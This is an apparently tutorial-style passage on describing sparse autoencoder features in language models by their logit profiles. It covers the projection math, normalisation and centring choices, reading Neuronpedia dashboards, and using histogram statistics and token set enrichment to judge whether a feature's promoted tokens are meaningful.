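# Describing sparse autoencoder features by the tokens they promote

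## Background: features, logits and two ways to describe a feature

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next word or word fragment. Few of the individual numbers have a meaning that a person could name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small research model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

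A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network used to separate such mixtures. Researchers train it to rebuild the language model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary, where each entry is a feature. In the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one feature is active mostly on Arabic script and another mostly on DNA sequences.

Training an SAE produces features without labels. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. That is too many to label by hand, so another language model usually writes the descriptions, which depend on the evidence it is given. Input-centric descriptions are based on the texts that activate a feature, while output-centric descriptions are based on the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely.

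### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block, which works on each position separately.

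Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. This total is the residual stream: the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the residual stream after layer $l$ is

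$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^l$ is the attention output and $m^l$ the MLP output. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A vector added at layer 5 can therefore arrive at the top of the stack intact.

There the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

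$$\pi = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z^{L})\,W_U, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{\pi_w}}{\sum_v e^{\pi_v}}.$$

RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned gain. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, a similar operation that also subtracts the mean. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds relative to every other token by about 2.7.

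### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes in one activation vector $x$, of length $n$, and does two things with it. The encoder computes a list of $M$ feature activations, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the list to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes the negative entries. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest, and JumpReLU, used in Gemma Scope, zeroes every entry below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature. The training objective penalises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and most versions add a penalty on the activations to keep them sparse. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without some pressure towards sparsity, the network could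 reproduce its input and not separate it into features. The dictionary also has many more features than $x$ has dimensions. The survey gives the example of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B with 32,000 and 128,000 features, 8 and 32 times the width of the model's residual stream.

Written out feature by feature, the decoder equation is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

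Every feature has two vectors. Its encoder direction, column $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines when the feature is active: the better $x$ aligns with it, the more active the feature. Its decoder direction $d_i$, row $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the vector that the active feature adds to the reconstruction. (Many papers transpose these matrices, so that decoder directions are columns.) Lieberum and colleagues start training with the two directions aligned but don't force them to stay aligned. The pattern a feature detects can therefore differ from the pattern it contributes, which can cause much of the disagreement between input-centric and output-centric descriptions. Lieberum and colleagues also call the learned entries "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model itself supposedly represents, while earlier work used "feature" for both.

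Researchers mainly attach SAEs to a layer's residual stream, MLP output or attention output. The choice affects how a feature can be connected to the logits. Decoder directions from residual-stream SAEs and from Gemma Scope's MLP-output SAEs are already in the space that the unembedding acts on. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs sit before the attention block's final linear map, so their decoder directions have to pass through that map before the unembedding is applied.

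The SAE is trained only on the model's activations, so a feature's effect on the model's predictions plays no part in how the SAE finds it. Bricken and colleagues conclude that a feature could in principle capture a regularity in the training text that the model doesn't use. They also conclude that when a feature does have a sensible effect on the output, this is independent evidence that the feature is real.

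### Changing a feature and measuring the effect

To find out what a feature does, researchers change it while the model runs and observe the effect on the output. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, typically by setting its activation to zero, though for larger components researchers often substitute the value from an unrelated prompt. Clamping fixes the activation at a chosen value, usually a high one, regardless of the input. Additive steering adds a multiple $\alpha d_i$ of the decoder direction to the model's activations. Clamping feature $i$ to a value $c$ adds $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$, which shrinks as the feature's own activation approaches $c$, while additive steering adds the same amount regardless of that activation.

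Any of these changes can reach the logits by several routes. The total effect is the whole change in the logits once every later layer has responded to the intervention. The direct effect is the part that travels straight up the residual stream, with the outputs of all later layers held at their original values. McGrath and colleagues show that the direct effect has a simple form. Hold the normalisation factor $s$ (the root mean square of the final vector) at its original value, and a change $\delta$ in the residual stream shifts the logits by

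$$\Delta\pi_{\text{direct}} = \frac{\delta}{s}\, G\, W_U,$$

where $G$ is the matrix of learned gains. Put a decoder direction in place of $\delta$ and the result is, up to scale, the feature's logit profile: one number per token, computed without running the model on any text. The formula also covers only the prediction made at the position where the feature is active. Influence on words further along has to go through an attention block, which makes it indirect.

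A layer's direct effect on a logit can differ considerably from its total effect. McGrath and colleagues compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 prompts that called for a factual completion. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token, then ablated the layer and measured how much that logit changed. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect implied, although one would expect it to do at least as much damage because it also deprives later layers of their input. Outside the late layers, the two measures barely correlated. The discrepancy arose because later layers compensated for the ablation. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one increased its own contribution, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. In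 the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

That experiment concerned whole layers and factual recall, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether single directions produce the same response. It is still a serious warning for output-centric description, because interpreting a component through the unembedding alone assumes that its direct effect is the one that matters.

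### Two questions about one feature

A feature can be described by the texts that activate it or by its effect on the model's output, and the two descriptions can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) opens with a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business but promotes the concept of war. Someone who saw only the activating texts would label it "business competition" and be surprised by what happens when they amplify it, while the promoted tokens alone would suggest the label "war" and lead them to look for the feature in military history. Together, the texts and tokens suggest a feature for war as a figure of speech in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

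Bricken and colleagues had already said that a good decomposition should let people interpret both when a feature is active and what its downstream effects are, and that the two interpretations should be consistent. The war feature shows that two descriptions can be consistent even when neither could be guessed from the other.

Most automated pipelines have described only what activates a feature. Their standard method, MaxAct, collects the texts on which the feature is most active and has an explainer model summarise them. Besides leaving out what the feature promotes, this makes the description depend on which texts are searched, and a feature that no text in the collection activates gets no description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two output-centric alternatives. VocabProj uses the feature's logit profile, and TokenChange uses the logit changes in real runs when the feature is clamped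 high. Someone who wants to use a feature to detect some kind of text needs to know what activates it, while someone who plans to steer with it needs to know what it promotes.

### From the logit lens to feature dashboards

The idea of interpreting a model's internal activations through its own vocabulary is older than SAEs for language models. McGrath and colleagues trace it to the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens takes the residual stream from a middle layer of GPT-2 and applies the unembedding directly, skipping the remaining layers. It works as well as it does because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so intermediate vectors tend to stay in roughly the same format as the final layer's output. Very early layers sometimes give nonsense, but in later layers the predictions become plausible and converge towards the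 model's final answer.

The logit lens decodes the whole state of the model at once. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the same projection to individual parts of the MLP. They wrote the block as a sum,

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i ,$$

in which each key $k_i$ detects a pattern in the input and each value $v_i$ is the vector that the block adds in response. The resemblance to the SAE's equations is plain: keys correspond to encoder directions and values to decoder directions. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern in the texts that activated each of 160 sampled keys. The researchers then multiplied each value by the output embedding and checked whether its top token was the word that actually followed in the key's strongest example. In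 layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. The test is a harsh one, with a single right answer out of some 270,000 tokens, so the comparison with chance says more than the low absolute figure. Even so, this was early evidence that the two sides of a unit line up better near the output.

Two years later Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped the demand for an exact next word and looked at the top 30 tokens of each value vector. Their argument for doing so is short. If $e_w$ is the output embedding of token $w$ and $m_i$ the coefficient that the current input gives to value $v_i$, then adding $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$. The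 score $e_w \cdot v_i$ does not depend on the input, which sets only the strength of the push. One ranking of the vocabulary can therefore stand for the vector in every context, at least as far as the direct effect goes. (SAE features suit this reading especially well, because their activations are never negative and so never flip the ranking.)

Some of the rankings were very coherent. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. Across the sample, annotators could assign about 37% of top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, and 55% in the Wikipedia model. They could also do this for 16% and 23% of the top tokens of random vectors, because people find themes even in arbitrary word lists. The same work includes an early case of steering by promoted tokens, in which raising the weights of just 10 value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output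 by almost half.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to dictionary features. They trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and published a page for every feature, showing its activating examples next to its effects on the logits. The Arabic-script feature shows how the two kinds of evidence can support each other. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Most of the feature's logit weights cluster around zero, but a small separate group of much higher weights belongs to Arabic characters and the byte fragments that encode them. The researchers also ablated the feature, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and pinned it at its maximum after a prompt of plain counting numbers, which produced samples consistent with their interpretation. Their model was a favourable case because it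 has no layers after the MLP, so the direct effect differs from the total effect only through the final normalisation. In a deep model, the two effects can differ as much as they do in Chinchilla.

Researchers now disagree about whether SAEs are the best source of features. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, though it is also releasing a new set covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) scored the model's own keys and values on a standard SAE benchmark and got results similar to those of SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, classifiers built on a few SAE features reached 0.846 accuracy and those built on the MLP's own units reached 0.827. Output-centric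 description can be used with either source, since a value vector goes through the unembedding exactly as a decoder direction does.

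## Computing and reading a logit profile

A logit profile comes from the last step of the model's own calculation. Suppose feature $i$ has activation $f$ at some position in the text, so that it adds $f d_i$ to the residual stream there. Call everything else that reaches the top of the stack $r$, including whatever the later layers add, and treat $r$ as fixed. The model divides the final vector $r + f d_i$ by its scale $s$ (the root mean square of its entries), applies the gains $G$ and multiplies by the unembedding:

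$$\pi = \frac{(r + f d_i)\,G\,W_U}{s} = \frac{r\,G\,W_U}{s} + \frac{f}{s}\,\ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = d_i\,G\,W_U .$$

The vector $\ell_i$ is the logit profile. As with an MLP's value vectors, the text determines only how strongly the vector affects the logits, in this case through the factor $f/s$.

Treating $r$ as fixed leaves out any response from later layers. It also assumes that a vector from the middle of the network is already in the final layer's format. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists this assumption as the main limitation of this kind of projection.

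### The calculation in order

1. Take the decoder direction $d_i$. If the SAE doesn't write to the residual stream directly, pass $d_i$ through the model's own output matrix first.
2. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract the mean of the vector's entries. With RMSNorm, skip this step.
3. Multiply each entry by the corresponding gain of the final norm.
4. Multiply by $W_U$ to get one score per token.
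5. Subtract the median or mean score from all the scores.
6. Sort, and keep the tokens at both ends.

Step 1 depends on what the SAE reconstructs:

| Activations the SAE reconstructs | Logit profile |
|---|---|
| Residual stream or MLP output | $d_i\,G\,W_U$ |
| MLP neurons, before the block's output matrix | $d_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,G\,W_U$ |
| Attention-head outputs, before the block's output matrix | $d_i\,W_O\,G\,W_U$ |

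Bricken and colleagues used the second form, since they trained on MLP neurons. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in an attention layer. They used the outputs before $W_O$ mixes them, so they could see which head each part of a decoder direction came from. One of their features is active on the second "black" in a text where "blackboard" has already appeared, and its top token is "board". The feature continues a repeated sequence, so the token it promotes should be expected to differ from the token it is active on.

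One matrix product gives the logit profiles of a whole dictionary, but the result is large. An SAE with 131,072 features, on a model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, has about 34 billion scores, so it makes sense to store only each feature's highest and lowest scores and a histogram of the rest.

### A toy example

Imagine a model with two dimensions, five tokens and gains of 1. The feature's decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6). Each score is the dot product of that direction with a token's column of $W_U$, so " hair" gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. (The space in front is part of the token.)

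| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Score minus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| " hair" | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| " Hair" | (1.5, 1) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| " dog" | (0, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0 |
| " the" | (−0.5, 0) | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| ")" | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −1.7 |

If the scale is 4 and the activation is 2, the feature adds half of each score to the logits: +1.1 for " hair" and −0.2 for " the". The gap between them widens by 1.3, which multiplies the odds of " hair" over " the" by $e^{1.3}$, or about 3.7. Doubling the activation to 4 widens the gap by 2.6 and squares the factor, to about 13.5.

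A feature's direct effect on the logits is linear in its activation, so its direct effect on the odds is exponential. An activation of 10 would multiply a token's odds by about 665, and an activation of 0.5 by only 1.4. A stray weak activation therefore does little to the model's predictions, at least by the direct path. This may partly explain why texts that activate a feature weakly are often harder to interpret than its strongest examples. In the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic made up 25% of the tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. The argument applies best to features in the last layers, because earlier features influence the output largely through the layers above them.

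The exponential growth levels off because the scale also depends on the feature. As the activation rises, $f d_i$ makes up more of the final vector, and normalization shrinks the whole vector more. In the toy model, the odds of " hair" over " the" eventually settle at about 40 to 1, whatever they were at the start. According to *further comments*, a technical note that accompanies the interpretability library TransformerLens, the scale can mostly be treated as a constant, but this should be reconsidered when the component under study makes up a good fraction of the residual stream's norm. That is already the case in the toy example, where a two-dimensional vector with a scale of 4 has a length of about 5.7 and an activation of 4 contributes a vector of length 4. In real models, the same problem arises when steering with a very large multiple of a decoder direction.

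Some components act mainly through the LayerNorm scale. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons", which write in directions that the unembedding ignores. Their output favours no token, but it changes the norm of the final vector, which makes the whole distribution flatter or sharper. A feature that worked this way would have a nearly flat logit profile but could still change the probability of every token.

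### Normalisation, gain and centring

Published formulas differ in how they handle the final norm. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the model's final norm to the feature vector $d_i$ alone, then multiply by $W_U$, as does *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026). When the model runs, it applies the norm to the whole residual stream, so dividing by the scale of $d_i$ alone gives values that never occur in the model.

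RMSNorm without its gains divides all of a feature's scores by the same number, so skipping it does not change the ranking of tokens within that feature. Skipping it matters more when comparing features. Liu and Deng compared the ordering of features with and without normalisation in 128 attention heads of Gemma-2-9B, and found average rank correlations between about 0.88 and 0.98. They measured attention scores, so the result carries over to logits only by analogy. Both methods are also shortcuts, and they did not check either against the scale in real runs, which would have required running the model on text.

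Leaving out the gains is a more serious change, because each gain scales a different dimension. For example, if we add a sixth token, " fur", with the vector (0.5, 2) to the toy vocabulary, its score without gains is 1.6, third after " hair" and " Hair". With gains of 0.5 and 1.5, the direction becomes (0.4, 0.9), and " fur" ranks first with a score of 2.0, compared with 1.7 for " hair".

LayerNorm adds two complications. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, so any part of a decoder direction that raises all entries equally has no direct effect. It also has a learned bias $b$, which contributes $b\,W_U$ to the logits whether or not the feature is active. Putting $d_i$ through the complete LayerNorm adds this same vector to every feature's profile, so the tokens it favours can appear in the lists of features that don't promote them. The bias should be left out because the feature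 doesn't affect it.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* can fold the gains into $W_U$ when it loads a model, and its standard processing does so, so applying them again by hand counts them twice. The same module can centre the unembedding, which changes the logits but not the log probabilities.

Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so a logit profile has no natural zero. Bricken and colleagues set zero at each feature's median score, while TransformerLens uses the mean. In the toy example the mean is 0.5, so " dog" has a raw score of 0.3, a median-centred score of 0 and a mean-centred score of −0.2. Whether the feature "promotes" or "suppresses" a token near the middle therefore depends on the choice of zero.

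Even a clearly positive score doesn't guarantee that a token becomes more likely. For a small increase in activation, the log probability of token $w$ changes in proportion to

$$\ell_{i,w} - \sum_v p_v\,\ell_{i,v},$$

its own score minus the average score weighted by the model's current probabilities. Suppose the toy model already gives " hair" a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly. The weighted average is then about 1.99, and " Hair", with a score of 1.8, loses probability when the feature becomes more active. Scores give relative pushes, and the outcome depends on which tokens were in contention.

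### Encoder or decoder, embedding or unembedding

A feature has two directions (encoder and decoder) and a model has two token matrices (embedding and unembedding), so there are four possible projections. The derivation above supports only the decoder with the unembedding as an account of the output. Projecting the encoder direction onto the embedding matrix scores how well each token's embedding matches that direction, and so predicts which tokens activate the feature. The two mixed pairings have no such direct interpretation, though they may still produce recognisable words if the matrices resemble each other.

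Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared all four on a small sample. For each variant, an explainer model wrote descriptions from the extracted tokens. A second model then used each description to write some sentences that should activate the feature and some that shouldn't. A description passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. The pass rates, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

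| Projection | Llama-3.1-8B (64 features) | GPT-2 small (24 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, unembedding | 0.27 (0.17–0.39) | 0.29 (0.12–0.50) |
| Encoder, unembedding | 0.14 (0.06–0.25) | 0.25 (0.12–0.46) |
| Decoder, embedding | 0.20 (0.11–0.31) | 0.25 (0.08–0.46) |
| Encoder, embedding | 0.16 (0.08–0.27) | 0.21 (0.08–0.42) |

The researchers concluded that the decoder generally does better. They then compared the two decoder variants on 700 features, and the unembedding variant scored higher in all three models, with 0.41 versus 0.37 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.14 versus 0.12 in Llama and 0.20 versus 0.13 in GPT-2.

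This evidence is weak. The intervals overlap in both experiments, and the winning variant's pass rate in Llama fell from 0.27 to 0.14 when the sample grew. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, so the "embedding" and "unembedding" variants use the same matrix in those models, and any difference between them must come from noise or from how they handle the final norm. The test also measured how well a description predicts the feature's inputs, which is an odd way to choose a method for describing outputs. The derivation supports using the decoder with the unembedding much more strongly than these figures do.

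Liu and Deng think that Gur-Arieh and colleagues were too quick to discard the projection of the encoder onto the embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, this projection gives coherent token lists mostly in the early layers, while projecting the decoder onto the unembedding gives them mostly in the later ones. The usual logit profile alone would therefore miss early features that respond to particular words. The two projections are much more alike in the Gemma 2 models. These models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the encoder and decoder directions of a typical feature in the 9-billion-parameter model have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The similarity drops to about 0.55 in the early layers, so the two projections aren't interchangeable even in Gemma 2.

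### Reading a dashboard

Most people see logit profiles on a feature dashboard, a web page that collects the evidence about one feature. The sae-vis library, announced in *SAE-VIS*, recreates the feature pages from Anthropic's research, and the public site Neuronpedia uses it to generate its own dashboards. According to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*, a dashboard usually includes statistics, positive and negative logits, top activating texts, automatic explanations and a box for testing the feature on new text.

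A Neuronpedia page for a feature from layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT happens to be about dashboards. These are the ends of its logit profile:

| Positive logits | Score | Negative logits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Dashboard" | 2.17 | " wymien" | −0.36 |
| "Dashboard" | 2.16 | " EconPapers" | −0.35 |
| "dashboard" | 2.08 | "wine" | −0.32 |
| " dashboard" | 2.02 | "Bitter" | −0.28 |
| " dashboards" | 1.60 | " bite" | −0.28 |
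| "ashboard" | 1.35 | "/*" | −0.28 |

(The negative column is a selection from the ten tokens on the page.)

The list of positive logits starts with one word in several spellings, with and without a capital or a leading space, followed by the fragment "ashboard". The tokens " DASH" and " Dash" appear further down, with values of about 1.2. This repetition is normal because the vocabulary has a separate entry for each spelling and the entries have similar unembedding vectors, so ten tokens can amount to one piece of evidence about the feature.

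The feature may make the model write "dashboard", or it may merely register that the current word is "dashboard". Both kinds of feature could have much the same profile because Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, which means the same vector represents a word in the input and scores it in the output. Only the activating texts can show whether the feature is active on the word itself or just before it.

**Activating texts.** Neuronpedia searched 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each for this page, or about 3.1 million tokens. The page lists an activation density of 0.003%. If that figure comes from the same sample, the feature was active on roughly 90 tokens, so a rare feature's examples can come from few tokens. The logit lists don't depend on the sample.

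The page shows two automatic explanations, "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and "dashboard". They come from different explainer models that were given different evidence. For the second, Neuronpedia gave the model the top ten promoted tokens along with the activating text, so that explanation does not independently confirm the positive logits.

Dashboards in this style also show a histogram of all tokens' scores, so readers can compare the two short lists with the rest. In the Arabic-script feature's histogram, the Arabic tokens are well separated from the central cluster. Bricken and colleagues left out extremely rare and never-used tokens, which can have erratic scores. They then found a matching feature in a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start. The Arabic tokens had high scores in both models, but the scores in the central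 cluster were largely uncorrelated. The researchers hypothesize that the central scores are interference, which would ideally be zero but can't be because of superposition.

That would explain why the negative list is so often unreadable. Among 256,000 tokens, some scores will be extreme even if they are all pure noise. If the scores follow a bell curve, the ten lowest will be about four standard deviations or more below the centre. The dashboard feature's lowest score is −0.36, a sixth the size of its highest, which is consistent with the negative list being just the left edge of the central cluster. An arbitrary list of ten tokens can easily include three that seem to share a theme, as "Wine", "Bitter" and " bite" do with taste here. A feature can also suppress tokens without a targeted negative side, because softmax lowers the probability of other tokens when a few logits rise.

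There are exceptions. On another Neuronpedia page, the positive list has "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and the negative list has " official" and " documentation" in several languages. The strongest scores on the two sides are similar in size, 0.66 and 0.51. Some newer pages, including this one, print negative scores without the minus sign. The feature may help the model move from a phrase like "official documentation" to the headings that follow, but the lists alone aren't enough to establish that.

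Scores of similar size on the positive and negative sides aren't enough to make a token list meaningful. A Neuronpedia page for a layer 7 feature of Gemma 3 1B has scores of up to 2.33 on the positive side and 2.17 on the negative side. The positive tokens are rare characters from several scripts plus the programming term "UnwrapRef", and the negative ones are mostly short English fragments such as "an", "ly" and "or". A Neuronpedia page for a Gemma 3 27B feature has a top score of only 1.13, but its positive list is plainly about building data dashboards, with tokens such as " plotly", "mapbox" and "dropdown". Raw scores from different models and SAEs aren't on a common scale, so it is more useful to compare a feature's top tokens with the rest of its own profile, as measures of the histogram's shape are meant to do.

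Even a clear group of high scores can overstate what a feature does. Bricken and colleagues list three ways this could happen: the scores may be too small to matter once multiplied by typical activations, the feature may be active only where other features have already made those tokens extremely unlikely, or the fixed-scale approximation may be poor. From ablation and pinning experiments, they concluded that none of these applied to the Arabic feature.

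## Deciding whether a feature's logit profile means anything

Every logit profile has ten top-scoring tokens, even if its scores are pure noise, and people readily find themes in arbitrary lists, as Geva and colleagues' annotators did with random vectors. Judging by eye is also impractical for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features. A first pass can use a few statistics that are quick to compute. Some describe the shape of the whole histogram of scores, while others measure how similar the top tokens are.

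### The shape of the histogram

Take a profile with scores $\ell_w$ for $V$ tokens and a mean score of $\mu$. Its standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis are

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_w (\ell_w-\mu)^2}, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \left(\frac{\ell_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurt} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \left(\frac{\ell_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 .$$

Standard deviation measures the spread of the scores. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right, among the promoted tokens, and negative when it is on the left. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme scores. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Adding a constant to every score changes none of these numbers. Doubling the length of the decoder direction doubles the standard deviation but doesn't change the skewness or kurtosis.

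Kurtosis is sensitive to a handful of outliers. Suppose GPT-2's 50,257 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 20 of them move up to 10. The standard deviation rises only to 1.02 and the skewness to about 0.36, but the kurtosis jumps from 3 to about 6.5. If instead half the vocabulary moves up by 1 and the other half down by 1, the standard deviation rises to 1.41 and the kurtosis falls to 2.5.

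*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses these statistics to classify MLP neurons by their effect on the logits, and reports three recurring types in GPT-2 medium. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens containing an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the scores of those that don't.

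SAE features show similar patterns. In the SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small's residual stream, a typical profile is a bell curve with a few outliers on the right, often related words. Others have the less ordinary shapes in this table:

| Class | Neurons, GPT-2 medium | SAE features, GPT-2 small, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | High skew, standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07; promote digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
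| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Negative skew, low kurtosis |
| Partition | High variance | High standard deviation, positive skew, low kurtosis; often two humps, separated by leading spaces and capital letters |

Another group of features has very high kurtosis and a small standard deviation. These features promote one token or very few, and the most extreme ones promote tokens that close a bracket or a quotation.

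The two columns agree only roughly. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis, but suppression features have low kurtosis, so the features may be partition features that work in narrower contexts. The feature classes have no exact boundaries, and nobody has counted how many features belong to each. The range of 0.03 to 0.07 applies only to this SAE, because standard deviation depends on the scale of the decoder directions and the unembedding. Gurnee's group avoided that problem by using the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and each token's unembedding vector, which does not depend on the length of either vector.

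A neuron's class does not indicate when it is active. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. They suspect that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and so help to calibrate the prediction. Someone who reads "suppresses years" off the profile might wrongly expect the neuron to be active mainly when no year is coming.

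### Testing a profile against sets of tokens

The ten tokens on a dashboard may not reveal a pattern that covers thousands. For example, the dashboard for feature 4467 in the GPT-2 small SAE doesn't make the feature's role obvious. But colouring the histogram by whether each token starts with a space separates the scores clearly and shows that the feature promotes tokens without a leading space.

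Token set enrichment analysis searches for such patterns automatically. It adapts a method from genetics, where biologists rank genes by activity and test whether the genes of a known pathway cluster near the top. For features, the procedure is as follows:

1. Assemble a library of token sets, such as all tokens made of digits.
2. Rank the vocabulary by the feature's scores.
3. Go down the ranking with a running sum that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it.
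4. Take the sum's largest departure from zero as the enrichment score.
5. Compare that score with the scores of random sets or rankings, and correct for the number of tests.
6. Plot the histogram separately for tokens inside and outside the set, and look at the exceptions.

In its simplest form, the running sum after $k$ tokens is

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{set tokens among the top } k}{|S|} - \frac{\text{other tokens among the top } k}{V-|S|},$$

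where $|S|$ is the size of the set. Imagine a vocabulary of ten tokens and a set of three. If the set's tokens rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, the sum peaks at 0.86. If they rank 2nd, 5th and 9th, it never gets above 0.24.

In the GPT-2 small SAE, this method linked feature 89 to tokens in capitals generally, rather than just two-letter abbreviations. Its top tokens suggest the narrower reading because they are mostly pairs of capital letters after a space. The enrichment score linked the feature to the library's full set of 2,775 tokens in capitals, and the split histogram supported this. In the texts, the feature also seems to improve predictions just before capitalised tokens that aren't simply two-letter ones.

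Feature 5382's score on verbs ending in "-ing" was the highest of any feature on the verb sets. The only tokens in that set it doesn't promote are " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the part-of-speech tagger had wrongly labelled as verbs, so here the feature matched English verbs more accurately than the set did.

These results are exploratory. They cover only the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, a filter that removes most suppression features in advance, and they omit step 5. That step is very important at this scale because testing 5,000 features against five sets gives 25,000 scores, and about 1,250 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone. The sets also overlap. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but many English forms are both, so the scores don't distinguish between the two.

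The main weakness is that somebody has to guess the sets beforehand. A feature that promotes bird names gets a notable score only if the library has a set of bird names or a similar set. Even a good guess may be too narrow. Feature 18206 scored highly for a list of the 300 most common girls' names, but it also promotes " Nicole" and " Louise", which aren't on the list.

One possible remedy is to learn the sets from the model. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on the unembedding vectors, so that each token's vector becomes a sum of shared components. The tokens with the strongest activations for a component form a group. They do this to explain logit-lens scores, but the unembedding maps a decoder direction to logits in the same way as any other vector, so the groups could also serve as a library for enrichment tests. The library would be imperfect, since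 in six models the components alone reproduced the sign of a logit difference, and its size to within 50%, in 72% to 81% of cases.

The same work shows a limit of any token list. The token " bug" has one unembedding vector for both insects and software faults, so its presence near the top of a profile doesn't show which sense applies. He and colleagues distinguished the senses of such words by which components contributed to the score in a given context. For 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B, eight components per sense were enough to identify the intended sense with 90% accuracy, compared with 41% when they shuffled the training labels.

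### Testing the top tokens against each other

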